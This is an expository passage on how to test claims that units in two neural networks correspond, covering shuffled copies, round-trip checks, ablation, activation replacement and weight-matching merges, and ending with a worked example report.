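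A method can pass the test and still do badly on independently trained networks. In *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022), the matching method first rescales every ReLU neuron's incoming weights to length 1, then pairs neurons by cosine similarity in a single pass from input to output. This recovers a shuffled copy almost surely, because every first-layer neuron has a similarity of exactly 1 with its own copy, and once the first layer is in order, the same holds for the next. It can fail only when two neurons have the same incoming weights. But a single pass did badly on independently trained ImageNet networks, where no neuron has an exact copy.

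Adding noise to the shuffled copy makes the test harder. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (2023) did this with three small networks that each store a sine wave, and still recovered the exact reordering using a network trained to predict it. The copy should also differ in every other way that leaves its function unchanged. For example, comparing the raw query matrices of attention heads works perfectly on a shuffled copy but is close to useless between independent runs, because heads from different runs use different bases. Rotating the copy's queries and keys before the test would expose this weakness.

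A fine-tuned copy gives a more realistic test, because training has changed the weights but the correct matches are still known. The researcher shuffles the copy's units and counts how many the program returns to their inherited positions. Zhu and colleagues' p-value for shared ancestry can't replace this count, because it can be tiny even when most pairs are wrong. Fine-tuned copies also share their parent's residual-stream basis, so matching with a weight-based score can work on them but fail on independently trained networks.

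### New data and chance

When a program picks the pair with the highest of thousands of scores, that score is high partly by chance. Choosing pairs on some documents and scoring them on others corrects for this. If the held-out documents are of the same kind, however, the test detects only chance matches. Detecting a pair that matches on prose but not on code requires a test on code.

The held-out score should then be compared with chance, such as the rotation baseline for neurons. The baseline for counts of recovered units is simpler, because a random one-to-one pairing matches one unit correctly on average, whatever the size of the layer. Recovering 40 of 4,096 neurons is therefore far above chance but still a poor result, since it is only about 1% of the layer.

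### Round trips through a third network

With a third independent run C, a researcher can match A to B, B to C and C to A, follow each unit around the loop, and count the units that return to themselves. If each step is right for 80% of units and the errors are unrelated, about 51% (0.8³) return. A low count shows that at least one of the three pairings is unreliable, even if all three have good scores.

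Weight matching fails this test, as the loop of three networks described earlier showed. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) point out in *C²M³* that weight matching may not even give the same pairs from A to B as from B to A. Comparing the two directions is therefore a useful, shorter check for weight matching. The check is uninformative when the Hungarian algorithm is used to match units by correlation, because swapping the two networks doesn't change the problem and so, except for ties, doesn't change the answer.

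The round-trip test works only on pairings computed separately. Matching every network to a common ordering, as Crisostomi and colleagues do, or to one chosen reference network makes every round trip perfect by construction, so a perfect round trip is not evidence for the match. The choice of reference also matters a good deal. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged five image classifiers by matching them to a reference network, one choice gave an accuracy as low as 65%.

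Recording where the other units end up also helps. If a unit returns as its own near duplicate, the group match is sound but the individual match is undetermined. A unit that returns as something unrelated was probably mismatched along the way. As with resampling, the researcher should shuffle the units before each step so that tie-breaking doesn't always send near duplicates back to themselves. Even a perfect return can be wrong if all three pairings contain the same error.

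### Removing and replacing units

To test whether two units do the same thing, a researcher can remove each from its network by fixing its activation at its average, then record how much the prediction changes at every token. If the units match, the two lists of changes should rise and fall together, and agree better than the lists for other units of similar importance. This test can reveal a false match between units that fire on the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions.

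A backup unit can make matching heads look different when they are removed. Suppose a head in A and its partner in B each add 2.0 to the score of the right answer. A also has a backup head that adds 1.8 when the first head is missing, and B has none. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 0.2 in A but by 2.0 in B, though the two heads do the same thing. Holding all other units at their normal activations during the removal stops the backup from responding, so the score falls by 2.0 in both networks. It is best to report both results, because the backup is a real difference between the networks.

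Replacement is a more direct test. Both networks process the same text, and the researcher overwrites unit u in A with the activity of its partner v in B, shifted and scaled to fit:

$$\tilde u_t=\bar u+\beta\,(v_t-\bar v),\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)(v_t-\bar v)}{\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2}$$

For neurons A and B in the five-token example used earlier to introduce correlation, β is 27/64 = 0.42. The replacement values are −0.27, 0.58, 0.58, 3.95 and 0.16, against true values of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 0. A ReLU neuron can't output −0.27, so that value becomes 0. Suppose the loss of A's network is normally 3.00, rises to 3.10 when A is held at its average, and is 3.02 when B's activity is used instead. Using B then removes 80% of the increase. If the second-best candidate removes 78%, the test gives little reason to prefer B.

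Replacement tests when the partner fires but not how its firing affects later layers, because the replaced unit keeps its own outgoing weights. Replacement therefore can't substitute for removal. With an attention head, the researcher can transplant the partner's attention pattern alone, which tests the pattern but not the OV matrix.

The fit should stay this simple, because work on model stitching shows the risk of a more flexible one. Stitching joins the first layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes the usual practice as fitting the joining layer on training data and scoring it on test data. This guards against a match that arises by chance in the training data, but a joining layer that is too flexible can still score well. In *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski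 and colleagues, 2023), small image classifiers joined by a convolution reached high accuracy even when the first network's layer came from much deeper than the layer it replaced. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the joining layer finds some other input that happens to work, rather than reproducing what the second network expects. Allowing only one scale and one shift per unit leaves far less room for this.

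Twins can pass all these tests in either order. If A1 and A2 have the same activations, as do B1 and B2, then B1 can replace A1 or A2 equally well, and both pairings hold up on new data. If the twins also have the same outgoing weights, removal can't distinguish them, and neither order is more correct even for the shuffled copy. If their outgoing weights differ, removal may favour one order, but only because of how the weights are divided between the twins, which the network's function doesn't determine. So passing a test is evidence for an individual pair only if the swapped pair fails it.

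### Whether two networks run the same algorithm

Two units may also look alike while their networks solve the task in different ways. Sun and Toneva designed their score, which separated sorting from counting networks, to detect this without fully interpreting either network.

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. The algorithm should survive such changes.
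2. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and check whether the first variant's internal activity is at least as close to its sibling's as to the other network's. Closeness here means how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same with the networks' roles exchanged.
4. Repeat for n rounds, and let s be the number of times that the sibling was closer. The score is

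$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

Ten rounds contain 20 comparisons. If the sibling is closer in 10 of them, the variants are indistinguishable and the score is 1. If it is closer in 17, s/n is 1.7 and the score is 0.3.

Sun and Toneva still used some interpretation in their comparison "without a full interpretation", because they relied on earlier studies that had found which parts matter to make variants of GPT-2 and Pythia for the name task. A high score can also arise because one network's variants differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the other network, so a pair of networks known to differ is a necessary control.

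They also prove a lower bound on how far apart the two algorithms are, where distance means how far a network running one algorithm can be from the nearest network running the other:

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{d-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{K+1}$$

Here d is the distance between the two networks' internal activity, δ₁ and δ₂ measure how poorly each network's layers and its output predict each other linearly, Δ is the difference between the outputs, and K limits how much a small change in the mechanism can change the activity. With d = 0.9, the three corrections at 0.1 each and K = 2, the algorithms are at least 0.2 apart. But similar activity implies similar algorithms only if the possible implementations of each algorithm are close together.

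The comparison doesn't pair units, and like CCA it is unaffected by linear maps, so a high score doesn't show that any neuron has a counterpart. Researchers can use the score to check how they word a claim. If it is near 0, they may still say that two heads attend to the same tokens, but they have little basis for saying that the heads play the same part in the same algorithm.

### What a successful merge shows

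Researchers often defend a pairing by showing that the two networks, once aligned, can be averaged without a loss barrier. They reason that averaging unrelated units should ruin them, so if the average works, the pairs must be right.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, show that the premise is false for very wide networks. They averaged independently trained image classifiers without any reordering and compared the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss after weight matching:

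| Network and data | Width | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times normal | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times normal | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times normal | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times normal | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Zhu and colleagues' theorem implies that the original numbering pairs units from independent runs at random. Averaging randomly paired units therefore worked about as well as averaging matched ones, or better. Shuffling the units again before averaging also left the accuracy high.

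This happens because most units in these networks are nearly idle. Take two networks with four hidden neurons, where A uses only neurons 1 and 2, B uses only 3 and 4, and all other weights are zero. Averaging halves each working neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so the merged network outputs a quarter of A's output plus a quarter of B's. A classifier picks the class with the highest output, and dividing by four doesn't change which class that is, so the merged network picks the same class as the sum of the two networks' outputs. The loss does rise, because the outputs are closer together, but multiplying them by a suitable constant corrects this. The merge succeeds even though every pair joins a working neuron to an idle one.

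The effect depends on strong weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights during training. With much weaker decay, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again. So the objection is strongest for very wide networks, where merging after weight matching also works best.

An earlier analysis undermines the argument even where matching helps. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured how much closer weight matching brings two networks. The distance between their weights fell by only about 7% for VGG11 and ResNet20 and by 18 to 20% for two small fully connected networks, although the barriers were low. If two sets of weights have equal norm and start out orthogonal, a 7% reduction leaves them with a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, so most of the weights still disagree.

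What the matching does align is a few important directions. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads the input along one direction v, multiplies by a singular value s and writes along another direction u. In these terms, the total that weight matching maximizes for a layer is

$$\sum_{i,j} s_i^{A}s_j^{B}\,\big(u_i^{A}\cdot P_\ell u_j^{B}\big)\big(v_i^{A}\cdot P_{\ell-1}v_j^{B}\big)$$

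The search first aligns the directions with large singular values, because they count most. Ito and colleagues found that the hidden layers' inputs also lie mostly along these directions, which is why aligning them keeps the merged network working. In VGG11 and ResNet20, the alignment of the dominant directions rose from nearly zero to only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

When a merge depends on only a few dominant directions, many pairings of individual units work about equally well. A dominant direction is a mixture of many units, each with its own share. If two units have shares of 0.50 and 0.49 in both networks, pairing the units with equal shares contributes 0.4901 to the alignment of that direction, and swapping the pairs contributes 0.4900. Units with similar shares in the dominant directions are therefore interchangeable for the merge, even if they differ clearly in other respects.

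The most damaging evidence seems to come from the same paper, which also reports a search for the reordering that directly minimizes the merged network's loss. For VGG11, this search gave a barrier of 0.06, compared with 0.035 for weight matching, but it left the distance between the weights unchanged and the dominant directions almost unaligned. The two methods therefore paired the units differently, and although both merges worked, at most one pairing can be right about every unit.

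A high barrier is also weak evidence against a pairing. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged five VGG16 classifiers, the merged network classified 11% of test images correctly, about the rate of guessing. Restoring the normal averages and variances of the activations raised accuracy to 62% without changing the pairs.

If networks merge well when matched but badly when their units are put in random orders, the matching has captured something real about how the layers' main directions correspond. This result supports a claim about whole layers, but supporting a claim about one pair of units requires swapping that pair alone and showing that something gets worse.

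### A worked report

Suppose A and B are independent runs of one design, and the claim concerns six neurons in the same layer of each. The correlations on held-out prose are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| A4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
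| A5 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| A6 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The best one-to-one matching has a total of 4.57. Before looking at these numbers, the researcher decided to assert a pair only if its score is at least 0.50, its margin is at least 0.10, and the score beats the rotation baseline, which is 0.30 here. The report states those rules, the seeds, the layer, the checkpoint, the texts and the matching method, and then lists the claims:

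| Claim | Score on prose | Score on code | Margin on prose | Sense of sameness claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Same responses, same effect on the output |
| A2 and B1 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.63 | Same responses, same effect with other units held fixed |
| A3 and B6 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.61 | Same responses, on prose only |
| A5 and A6 with B2 and B5, as groups | 0.94 (average) | 0.93 (average) | 0.86 | The groups respond to the same inputs |
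| A4: no counterpart found | 0.25 at best | 0.21 at best | – | None |

The researcher worded the entry for A2 cautiously because removing A2 changed the loss by only 0.01, while removing B1 changed it by 0.12. With the other units held fixed, removing A2 changed the loss by 0.11 and removing B1 changed it by 0.12, so A probably has a backup that B lacks. The researcher did not test removing A3 and therefore makes no claim about its effect. All the claims are about convergence, since no unit in A shares ancestry with any unit in B.

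For the twins, the margin of 0.86 is the drop in the total when at least one of them must be matched outside the group. Within the group, pairing A5 with B2 and A6 with B5 scores 0.02 higher than the crossed pairing on prose and 0.01 lower on code. On round trips through a third run, A5 was matched back to A6 about half the time. The report therefore gives only the group match, without individual pairs.

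A large margin is not enough to establish a match. The matching pairs A4 with B3, and forbidding that pair lowers the total by 0.61, as much as for A3 and B6. But the margin is large only because every other neuron in B has a better partner. The pair's score of 0.22 is below the baseline, so the report leaves A4 unmatched. No neuron in this layer of B met the rules as a match for A4 on these texts. A4 may still have a counterpart in another layer, or B may spread the same signal over several neurons.
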